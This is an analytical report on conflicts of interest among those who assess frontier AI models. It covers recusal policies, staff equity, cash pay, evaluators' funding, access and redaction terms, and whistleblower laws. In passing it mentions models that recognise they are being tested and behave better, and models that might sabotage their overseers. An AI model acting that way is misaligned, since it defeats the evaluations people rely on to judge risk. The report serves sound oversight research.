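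Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, is more detailed. Staff, board members and some contractors must report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation. Transluce recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a "significant financial interest" in it, directly or through a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant. The policy doesn't define "significant". Transluce can also recuse people for lesser conflicts or have someone check their work more closely.

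METR tests whether a conflict of interest would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less. If it would, METR may disclose the conflict instead of requiring recusal.

The evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on METR's October assessment is a hard case for these rules. The federal statute would have barred an official in that position from the work unless the agency granted a waiver. Apollo's rule applies only if a possible salary counts as a financial interest. It is also unclear whether Transluce's rule covers an evaluator who doesn't yet work for the developer, but its duty to report potential conflicts should at least reveal the talks. METR's test covers the case most clearly, since many outsiders would trust the assessment less. Yet METR kept the evaluator on the assessment and disclosed the talks, as Bak-Coleman recounts.

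The table adds two simpler cases, with the results that the published wording seems to require.

| Assessor's tie to the developer | Federal statute | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job talks | Recusal | Unclear | Must report, recusal unclear | Mitigate or disclose |
| Husband with $6.0 million in shares | Recusal | Unclear | Recusal | Mitigate or disclose |
| 15 shares of her own, worth $1,800 | Exempt | Recusal | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

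Apollo's rule is the strictest for an assessor who owns 15 shares, but it may be the most lenient for one whose husband has a $6.0 million stake. Apollo describes only some details of its internal policy, so it may handle spouses sensibly in practice. But if a published rule explicitly covered spouses and job negotiations, nobody would have to guess. These evaluators could adopt the statute's list of whose interests count without adopting its criminal penalties.

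Recusal can also be partial. According to Bak-Coleman, American heart associations let an expert with a relevant tie discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. They also count ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion. Britain's public research funders are stricter. UKRI's *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists* treats any shares in a company named in a grant application as a conflict. The Medical Research Council's *Conflicts of interest* warns panellists with a conflict that they may have to leave the room for the whole discussion and may lose access to the reviewers' comments.

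The heart associations' version keeps the expert's knowledge available, but it also lets her persuade the people who vote. This is a real drawback, because bias can affect which evidence someone remembers and mentions. It is probably worth accepting when she has facts no one else has, such as how a safeguard works, but when the panel mostly needs an opinion, it can ask someone else.

### Recusal inside a company whose staff own shares

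Recusal works when a few people have conflicts and others can take their place, but nearly everyone in an AI company has the same conflict. The estimated median holding at Anthropic, about $10 million, is more than 600 times the federal limit for small holdings. If Anthropic had applied that limit to its survey about Opus 4.6, it might have had to exclude every employee.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rule that removes staff from a safety assessment because of their shares. Anthropic does apply such a standard to outsiders, writing in its October announcement that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". The reason for that standard applies equally to employees.

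Anthropic also bars the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect most of its board, from directly holding company stock, Fortune reported in October 2026. That shows a ban is possible for a small group with a defined role. But the trustees don't test models or normally decide on releases. A ban would protect more judgements if it covered the people who write and approve the Risk Report.

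The company could still use recusal selectively. Employees with large holdings could explain how the model works and what the tests found, while someone without shares interpreted the results and wrote the conclusion. In the survey about replacing a junior researcher, shareholders could answer the questions but not decide which answers to follow up. The person writing the conclusion would also need protection from managers who own shares, because their wishes could influence her even after they had formally withdrawn. The auditor rule covers the chain of command for much the same reason.

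Recusing the final decision-makers is harder. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer stepped aside, someone else with the authority to delay a launch would need to decide, such as a board committee whose members own no shares. Those directors would know less about the model and might depend on the executives' staff for advice, but they could reject a recommendation without losing money.

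### The proposal to pay assessors in cash

A company that can't find assessors without shares can pay its assessors in cash instead, as Adam Scholl proposed in a September 2024 online forum post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. The proposal covers staff at AI companies who judge whether models are safe to build and release. Scholl argues that nearly everyone whose job is to raise the alarm could personally lose a great deal by doing so, and that companies could avoid this by changing how they pay these staff.

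Some readers of the proposal worried about cost. One put a mid-level engineer's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing a thousand people's equity with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year. Another replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. For thirty assessors, the same figures come to about $18 million a year, which a company worth $1.6 trillion can easily afford. A struggling start-up would find it harder, but it too can sell shares to investors and pay staff with the proceeds.

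Recruitment is a more serious problem, because people join AI companies partly in the hope that their shares will rise sharply. An assessor who took $600,000 in cash instead of Anthropic shares at the last private round's price of $58.90 would have missed a gain of about $620,000 by early December. She would also have avoided the risk of a loss, but a good engineer choosing between two teams may care more about what her colleagues have made. The company could offer extra cash to make up for this. It should need to offer less as it matures, since a share worth $120 probably has less room to multiply in value than one worth $3.

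Moving between teams also becomes harder. An engineer with $6 million of stock who wanted to spend a year testing models would first have to sell it. Commenters expected this to discourage people from taking or leaving the role, and the company would have to define who counts as an assessor. It could make moving easier by converting the engineer's unvested shares to cash at the price on the day she moves. When she returned to engineering, she could receive new shares at the price on that day, so she would have little reason to want a high price in the meantime.

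One commenter said the strongest objection to paying assessors in cash is that shares make a warning more credible. If an employee with $6.0 million of stock says the company should stop, her colleagues know that she will lose money too. The company might ignore a tester paid in cash because she seems like an outsider or a member of a rival "AI safety" tribe. Scholl replied that a sound process wouldn't depend on how loyal the assessor seemed or what the warning cost her. The commenter agreed but didn't expect companies to have such a process, and still favoured cash on balance.

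Owning shares in the developer makes an assessor's warnings more credible but their reassurances less credible. Most published assessments are reassuring, since developers generally release a model only after their assessors have judged the risk acceptable. Paying assessors in cash would therefore make the assessments that outsiders see most often more credible. Companies could also protect assessors' standing by promoting them to senior positions and giving them real authority over launches, though assessors who hope for promotion would then have a career stake.

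It isn't clear how much bias cash pay would remove, since the advisers in the valuation experiment were biased even on a fixed fee. Paying a small team in cash is worth trying mainly because it would cost little and would provide the first real evidence on whether it reduces bias.

### Carlsmith's decision to take the shares

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and what worried him about it. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and counts Anthropic among the companies that could cause this. A commenter, apparently Scholl, asked why he felt comfortable taking equity.

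Carlsmith replied that shares could distort an employee's beliefs about safety, but could also produce "a more straightforward misalignment" between what is good for a shareholder and what is good for the world. A shareholder might see the danger and still prefer to launch.

Paying assessors in cash can give the company more accurate estimates without changing its decision. Suppose an assessor without shares correctly estimates a 3% chance that a model will cause an accident that destroys the company, and the executive who decides whether to launch believes her. In the earlier example, delay costs shareholders 5% of the company's value, so launching is still better for the value of the executive's own shares, even though delay is better at any risk above about 0.7% when everyone's losses are counted. To fix this, the company would have to change the executive's incentives or give the decision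 to someone else.

An accurate estimate still helps, because an executive who overrules a written estimate of 3% has to defend that decision to the board. If bias lowers the estimate to 0.5%, the executive may never realise there is a decision to defend.

Carlsmith decided to accept the equity and the conflict "for now". His reasons included what he could donate, but also security, freedom to choose his next job, helping his family and perhaps having children. He wrote that he might give up the shares later if his role or his view of the costs changed. The weakness of this plan is that he would be deciding whether to give up the shares after they had begun to influence him. Setting the conditions in advance, such as a role in release decisions or a holding above a certain value, would make it easier to follow through.

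Carlsmith was also unsure which rule to support. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay the same. If it did neither, safety staff who cared about conflicts would have to refuse the shares and accept much lower pay. He worried that this would push strong researchers towards other teams, particularly those who care about both safety and money. That seems right, and it is a reason for the company to change the contract instead of relying on individuals to give up pay. A voluntary system would also select for people with unusual principles or existing wealth, which might improve independence but would shrink an already small field.

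In the same discussion, the Anthropic employee who has pledged half his equity said he couldn't recall thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for steps that would cost it money. A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word. He may be right about himself, but the forensic experts also sincerely denied being influenced.

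The employee had considered irrevocably giving away all his equity, mainly so that Anthropic would have at least one person visibly free of this bias in a crisis. Someone suggested in reply that this mattered more for Carlsmith, who might someday hold a role that required public trust. Somebody else pointed out that the best choice depends on the audience. Colleagues may listen more closely to a fellow shareholder who says "we're in the same boat". The public can't easily tell what serves the company's interest, and many people assume that even warnings of extinction are marketing. A company that wants credibility with both audiences could have some assessors with shares and some without.

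### Other ways to pay assessors

There are several compromises between ordinary shares and cash. The table applies some of them to an assessor with $6.0 million at stake, assuming an alarming finding lowers the developer's share price by 5%.

| How she holds the money | Her loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shares she can sell now | $300,000 | Full conflict until she sells |
| Shares she must hold for three years | $300,000 | Full conflict through many assessments |
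| Promised shares of a fixed cash value | None before payment | The conflict returns if she keeps the shares |
| A diversified fund with 2% in the developer | $6,000 | She loses more if all AI companies fall |
| Cash the company can reclaim after a failure | None | Little effect on rare disasters |

Fixing the cash value of share awards is perhaps the easiest change for a listed company. The company promises an assessor, say, $600,000 of shares on a given date and sets the number of shares by that day's price. At $120 a share she gets 5,000, and at $114 she gets about 5,263. A fall in price before payment doesn't reduce the value she receives, unless the company fails. She needs to sell the shares as soon as she gets them so that later price changes don't affect her, and the company could do this for her automatically.

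Making staff wait to sell their shares works like a longer lock-up, so it mostly prolongs an assessor's conflict of interest. It is more useful for an executive who might otherwise launch a risky model and then sell.

A diversified fund removes most of an assessor's exposure to one developer but leaves her with some exposure to the AI industry. Suppose she has $6 million in a fund, a third of it in companies that depend on AI, and those companies all fall 5% after a finding suggests that all advanced models are dangerous. She loses $100,000, compared with $300,000 if the whole sum had been in the developer's shares and they had also fallen 5%. Carlsmith already owned shares in other listed AI companies when he joined Anthropic, so he would have had a stake in the industry even if he had been paid only in cash. Scholl thought people with influence over risk assessments should ideally sell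 such investments too, though it is hard to avoid AI companies entirely when they make up so much of the stock market.

If the company can take money back from an assessor after a serious failure, she has a direct reason to look for danger. If she could lose $500,000 over a model she had cleared, a 10% chance of failure would cost her $50,000 on average, but a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would cost her only $500. After the worst disasters, no one would collect the money. She would also lose nothing by raising a false alarm, so she might call every close case dangerous.

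Punishing bad outcomes is also unfair to careful assessors. If an assessor correctly says that each of ten models has a 10% chance of causing an incident, we should expect about one incident. The company should therefore reclaim pay when someone hid evidence or skipped a required test, not simply because something went wrong.

If a listed American company corrects a material error in its accounts, it must take back any bonus that its executives received because of the wrong figures during the previous three years, even if the executives did nothing wrong. A similar rule could cover a Risk Report that turned out to omit a known danger. It would fit executives better than assessors, since executives approve the report and own far more shares. However, somebody other than those executives would have to decide whether the omission was serious.

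The discussion of Scholl's proposal produced two more schemes. One was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. This would give holders a stake in that outcome, but the company would need someone to judge when the condition had been met, and staff might wait decades for their money. The other scheme was to pay assessors nothing until events proved them right, and then award them a huge prize. Someone replied that this would exclude anyone without savings, and that people who work unpaid are often rewarded by someone else.

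## Whether outside evaluators are independent

A developer whose own assessors have conflicts of interest can ask outsiders to check their work. But an outside evaluator that owns no shares in the developer may still depend on it for money, access to its models or permission to publish. An evaluator can be independent in one of these respects but not another. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, but it needs Anthropic's permission to examine the company from the inside.

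### Who pays

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with access like an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company says pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

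Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees. Its revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so even $1 billion from Anthropic over five years would be about 0.3% of its revenue. But Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use Claude. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic has described a dedicated business group at Accenture and plans involving about 30,000 of its professionals. An alarming report about Claude could worry the clients those people advise.

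A client that provides only a small share of a firm's revenue can also influence the staff who handle its account. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, but the partners who handled the account had far more to lose from upsetting Enron than the firm did. At Accenture, the staff in the comparable position work in Faculty, the AI business that leads the evaluation.

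Apollo Research charges fees and is much smaller than Accenture, so losing one developer's business could hurt it more.

METR relies on donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it run their models without paying (tokens are the fragments of text by which developers measure use). METR could probably afford to buy some of these, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which aren't for sale.

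Transluce accepts donations from developers' staff and reports in its independence policy that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donors attached no restrictions, and the companies gave nothing. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and as of November 2026 it had never done a paid evaluation.

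If Anthropic's employees stopped giving, Transluce could lose about a third of its income. Each donor's influence depends on how many there are, which isn't in the policy. One donor giving the full 32% could threaten the budget alone, but forty giving 0.8% each would have to act together. The donors may not want favorable reports anyway. Anthropic employees who fund an evaluator presumably think evaluation is worthwhile, although their own shares could fall if Transluce found something alarming about Claude.

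The 32% may also understate how much money came from Anthropic shares, because Transluce counts only donors who were employees when they gave. If a researcher left Anthropic in March with $10 million in shares and donated in April, the figure would not include that donation. As worded, METR's ban has the same gap, since it mentions employees but not former employees.

### Whether philanthropy solves the problem

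Bak-Coleman argued on 28 November that evaluators funded by donations are not really independent either, because billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine the same structure with BP and Shell as the companies, and doubted that putting a nonprofit in the middle removes the influence.

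METR argues that donations let it choose its own research and help keep that research accurate. Donations are also the main alternative to fees until there is a pooled fund. If evaluators turned down every donor with a connection to AI, some would have to close or start charging the companies they assess, which would make their conflict of interest more direct.

Bak-Coleman's comparisons with other industries are strongest where a company pays for research on its own product. The tobacco example is a foundation funded by Philip Morris, and the drug example is the Cochrane review of company-sponsored studies. Both look more like Anthropic paying Accenture than like a billionaire giving to METR. A donor with $10 billion, including $100 million in Anthropic shares, would lose $5 million, or 0.05% of the fortune, if the share price fell 5%. A donor with everything in Anthropic would lose 5% of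 the fortune and have much more reason to care what an evaluator finds.

A map of connections also can't show whether any donor asked an evaluator to change a report, or whether any evaluator softened one. But Bak-Coleman's point is partly about legitimacy, and that part is harder to rebut. Someone who finds the same few names among the funders, boards and former employers of several evaluators may trust their reports less, even if every report is accurate.

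The problem could grow now that Anthropic's staff can sell shares. Their awards were worth $232 billion at the offer price. If they gave 0.1% of that to evaluators, the donations would total $232 million, more than three times what METR raised in those six months. METR would have to refuse the part that came from current employees. Evaluators that accepted such donations could come to rely on the success of a company they are supposed to check.

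### Who grants access

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to models, however they are funded. Until recently, they often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger can depend as much on the company's own monitoring as on the model. A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

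Embedded evaluators can look at these earlier stages, but the developer decides how much they see. Anthropic has given six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the company also supplied equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access.

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too. The first agreements, which OpenAI announced in November, offer less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators and was glad the work was happening, but concluded that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment.

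Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo has placed six people at OpenAI for four months. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that, according to Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI took the team's job to be examining a single part of how it trained a single model. The terms also fell short of Apollo's own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, as Apollo had already acknowledged. If a danger is equally likely to arise in any of ten parts of a model's training, even an excellent team that can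 examine only one part will miss it at least 90% of the time.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Mowshowitz quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities for studying that run, within the agreed limits on access and resources. This seems a reasonable compromise for a first assessment. A developer can sensibly limit which systems outsiders examine, but it shouldn't also choose what they look for.

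OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It has good reason to check people who will see unreleased models. However, a developer could use the same power to keep out an evaluator who had written a harsh report. Requiring the developer to give a written reason for every rejection would make this harder.

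Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This lets it bypass an unhelpful manager, but the final decision stays within OpenAI's organisation.

### Who controls publication

A developer can usually keep some material out of an evaluator's published report, and the exact terms of this redaction right vary a lot.

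| Assessment | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can still tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review for Anthropic, on older terms | Any part, or the whole review | Whatever Anthropic allows |
| METR's October assessment at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, and some of what employees say | How this limits its conclusions |
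| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether this meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely under the older terms, which were the worst for independence on paper. Anthropic redacted nothing, however, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

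*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up the veto in the arrangement it announced on 15 October. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. The following month, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk.

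METR therefore had better terms but much heavier redactions, probably because it saw far more. The misalignment review relied only on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, while the October team had extensive access to other private data. A developer has less to redact when an evaluator sees less confidential information, so the amount redacted is a poor measure of the evaluator's independence.

Heavy redaction is still a problem for readers, because the secrets Anthropic wanted to keep from rivals concerned the subject of the assessment. If Anthropic has found an especially effective way to use AI in its research, the details are both the strongest evidence of acceleration and the most useful information for a rival. A company that redacts only genuine secrets could therefore unintentionally remove more of the alarming evidence than of the reassuring evidence.

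Suppose an evaluator has five alarming and five reassuring pieces of important evidence, and the developer removes four of the alarming ones and one of the reassuring ones. Readers then see one alarming piece and four reassuring ones. The evaluator's conclusion may still be right, but it will look poorly supported, and people who dislike it can easily dismiss it.

METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also state how many of the redacted items supported its conclusions and how many weakened them. This wouldn't work for some redactions, which METR says are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove.

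Cotra argued that evaluators should publish more of their evidence, so that readers have to trust only their honesty, not their judgement on hard scientific questions. Openness would also make it harder for developers to get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator. When a developer redacts most of the best evidence, readers have to trust even a good evaluator's judgement.

Redaction rights don't always have this effect. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it marks, none of them redacted anything important to its conclusions.

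OpenAI's terms add two unusual restrictions, one on Apollo and one on OpenAI itself. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours and honest mistakes. But if an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a safety monitor for a week, and no accessible record shows it, OpenAI can prevent Apollo from publishing the claim by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The second restriction is that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

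The other restriction, which bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, could do more harm. Transluce's public report won't cover the kind of system that alarmed many employees in November. The Safety and Security Committee will get the full version and could act on it, but nobody outside would be able to tell whether it should have acted.

A neutral referee could settle disputes about redactions. In March, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's sabotage report and judged the company's redactions by criteria that included their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. A referee could apply the same criteria to what Anthropic removes from METR's reports. The referee would need to understand the redacted information well enough to judge whether it would help a rival, and the developer would have to trust one more outsider with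 it.

### Who owns shares

In its October announcement, Anthropic rules out shares for its evaluators and says they shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. The second condition is harder to meet, since Anthropic pays one evaluator and provides another with equipment and workspace.

The company's scaling policy sets a looser standard for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. They should know AI safety research, have reason to be candid and have no major conflicts of interest. A reviewer with fifteen Anthropic shares would probably meet that standard but fail the October one. The stricter rule seems better here, because selling $1,800 of shares is easy and avoids disputes over which conflicts are major.

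In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no equity in the developer and that other team members disclose any they hold. This would let a team use a specialist who can't easily sell her shares, such as a former employee still subject to a lock-up. It also applies the stricter rule to the person most responsible for the conclusion.

The drawback is that junior members make many of the small decisions that can bias a result. One of them may decide whether to rerun an alarming test or how hard to try to make a model misbehave, and the lead may never hear about it. The auditor rule avoids this by banning shares for the whole team. An AI evaluation team could instead give the shareholder a narrower job, such as explaining how a safeguard works, and leave the testing to someone else.

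Shares in a rival can distort an assessment too. An evaluator who owned shares in OpenAI could gain if a damaging report on Anthropic sent customers to OpenAI. Anthropic's rule mentions only the company under evaluation, so it wouldn't necessarily exclude her. The simplest rule would bar direct holdings in any frontier AI developer and allow diversified funds.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire as an assessor. Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire gave Anthropic a stake in Goodfire, so that investment doesn't make Goodfire's staff richer when Anthropic's share price rises.

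Anthropic could still try to influence Goodfire as an investor, but it has little financial reason to do so. A hypothetical 1% stake in a company worth $5 billion would be worth $50 million, or about 0.003% of Anthropic's own value in early December. Even a much larger stake would be worth very little compared with what Anthropic would gain from a rival's setback. OpenAI may reasonably worry more about its secrets reaching an investor in Goodfire than about Goodfire's findings.

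Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI looks like the larger conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned down the offer. Refusing so much money is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire might hope for another offer, much as an individual evaluator might hope for a job at a company they evaluate.

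Goodfire's work at OpenAI is also closer to consulting than to an audit. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training and will publish some of what it learns, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this "seems a lot like" contract work, and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. The work may well make the models safer, but listing it with assessments meant to inform the public causes confusion, because the two jobs need different amounts of independence.

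### What would make evaluators more independent

A pooled fund would collect money from several developers and pay evaluators through managers whom no single developer controls. If four developers contributed equally and one left in anger, the fund would lose a quarter of its money, while an evaluator with only one paying client could lose all of its income. Evaluators would then want to please the managers, who would need to recognise good work and tolerate unpopular findings. If the fund were voluntary, the developer with the worst results would have the most reason to leave. A compulsory levy would keep developers from withdrawing their money, but it would need a law.

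Pooled funding would sacrifice little expertise, because the same people could do the work, but it wouldn't give them any access. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and OpenAI still decides which models Transluce sees. Changing who pays would therefore leave the more restrictive parts of that agreement in place.

If a third party assigned evaluators, developers could not choose lenient ones. The Gujarat trial assigned pollution auditors at random and made other changes, and false reports of compliance fell sharply. But Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, while only two or three organisations may be able to judge whether a model would sabotage its overseers. Excluding those with conflicts of interest might leave only one. The third party could keep separate lists for separate risks, so that a biosecurity team never had to assess sabotage.

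Having a third party assign evaluators could also reduce their access. Anthropic let METR into its offices after the two had worked together on several reviews, and it might show much less to a team it had never met. Developers could keep a limited right to object to an assigned team on security grounds, with the third party deciding whether the objection was genuine.

Non-renewable, fixed-term contracts address evaluators' fear that a harsh report will lose them future work. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year and renews the contract 90% of the time. Each renewal leads to ten years of work on average, worth $20 million. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal from 90% to 60%, the evaluator loses $6 million in expected revenue, three times its annual fee. Under a non-renewable three-year contract that the developer can end only for a serious breach, a harsh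 report would not reduce the evaluator's income from that developer.

The contract would have to guarantee the evaluator access as well as money. Otherwise, a developer could keep paying the evaluator for three years while showing it almost nothing.

Rotating evaluators limits friendships as well as the hope of repeat business. Under American rules, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must step down after five years, but the accounting firm can keep the client. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices may need a shorter limit, because they see its staff every day. However, rotation also loses knowledge. If a new evaluator needs six months to learn a developer's systems, that takes up half of a one-year posting but only a sixth of a three-year one. Replacing individuals while keeping the same organisation loses less, since colleagues can pass on what they know, but an organisation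 as small as METR has few people to rotate.

Government evaluators could change access the most if they had legal powers. Being a government body doesn't help much if the developer can still decide what to show. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, got only three working days with Opus 4.6. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators borrows from the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In the United States, those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which gets most of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates, but a plant can't choose its inspector or refuse to have one back.

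Governments would struggle to hire enough evaluators, because the people they need could earn several times as much at a developer. They could partly avoid this by paying nonprofits to do the work. The AI Security Institute already funds METR, which also has a contract with the European AI Office. Evaluators would then worry about pleasing a government instead of a company. That would usually be an improvement, but less so if the government were a large customer of the developer or wanted its country's companies to win.

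## How evaluators can be held accountable

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still do careless work. People are accountable for a judgement when they have to explain it, someone else can check it, and they face a consequence if it was careless or dishonest. If nobody can check an explanation, it only has to sound good, and people can ignore a check that has no consequences.

The consequences for an evaluator should depend on what went wrong. Suppose an evaluator clears a model, and six months later it helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack. If she ran every test a competent colleague would have run, she made an honest mistake. If she skipped a test she knew was standard because the launch was close, she was negligent. If she saw an alarming result and left it out of her report, she concealed it. The attack alone doesn't show which of these happened, so anyone judging her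 needs a record of what she knew and did at the time.

In a single report, a biased assessor's choices may look like honest mistakes. Bias becomes a more likely explanation if forty reports by the same assessor all lean the same way. Holding assessors accountable for bias therefore depends more on reviewing many of their reports than on punishing individual errors.

### Reporting a breach inside the company

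Anthropic has a separate policy for staff who suspect a breach of its scaling policy. In March 2026 it published an update that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, pointed out that the first published version covered only breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic said that other policies, which it had not published, covered other misconduct.

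An Anthropic employee can report a concern through an outside firm's platform, from a personal device and even after leaving the company. She gets a password that lets her return to answer questions without giving her name. The report goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but she can send it to the board if she doesn't trust the officer. The 2024 version of the scaling policy required Anthropic to investigate such reports and the officer to regularly tell the board about substantial cases and overall trends. The policy also protects whistleblowers from retaliation. But if only one person ran a test, a complaint about that test reveals who complained.

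The officer who receives these reports also shares the final say on Risk Reports. Sam McCandlish has held the post, and AI Productivity reports that Jared Kaplan took it on under the 2024 policy. Both are co-founders with a founder's shareholding. If someone complained that a Risk Report understated a danger, the officer would have to look for faults in a document he had approved, and finding them could cost him a lot of money. One employee's description of the system named Daniela Amodei, also a founder, as the board's contact at the time. None of this shows that anyone has mishandled a report, but it is a good reason to send some complaints elsewhere.

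Many complaints are probably about small matters, such as the evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024, and the officer can handle these well. Complaints about a verdict on risk could go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. Hearing directly from staff would help the trustees decide when to use these powers.

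OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, with an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. Staff can use it to report both breaches of the Preparedness Framework and other misconduct, so they don't have to classify a problem before reporting it. OpenAI promises in the framework to investigate, but gives less detail than Anthropic's policy about who investigates and what the board is told. Transluce's right to take concerns straight to a board-level committee is a useful addition because its staff don't depend on an OpenAI manager for their pay. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems would both be much less useful under exit agreements like the ones OpenAI dropped in 2024.

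### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws about catastrophic risks from frontier models. California and Illinois define these as risks that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as damage under the Illinois law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
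|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Rules on auditors' conflicts | None | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

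California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Illinois has the same exception, and PolicyRisk describes a similar one in New York.

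This wording covers concealment and some negligence, because an unreasonable statement is illegal even if it was sincere. It probably doesn't cover most motivated reasoning. If an assessor's shares led her to accept the more reassuring of two reasonable readings of the evidence, her employer could publish her conclusion without breaking the law.

The whistleblower sections in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, which includes most of a developer's own assessors. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The sections don't cover reports to journalists. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the protection.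 Embedded evaluators probably fall outside it too because they work for someone else.

Large developers in both states must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to update the person who reported every month and to report to officers and directors at least quarterly. Developers may withhold a complaint from an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing, but an officer who isn't accused still sees it, no matter how many shares they own.

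New York's original law had a whistleblower section that covered contractors, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final amendments removed it. Employees there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

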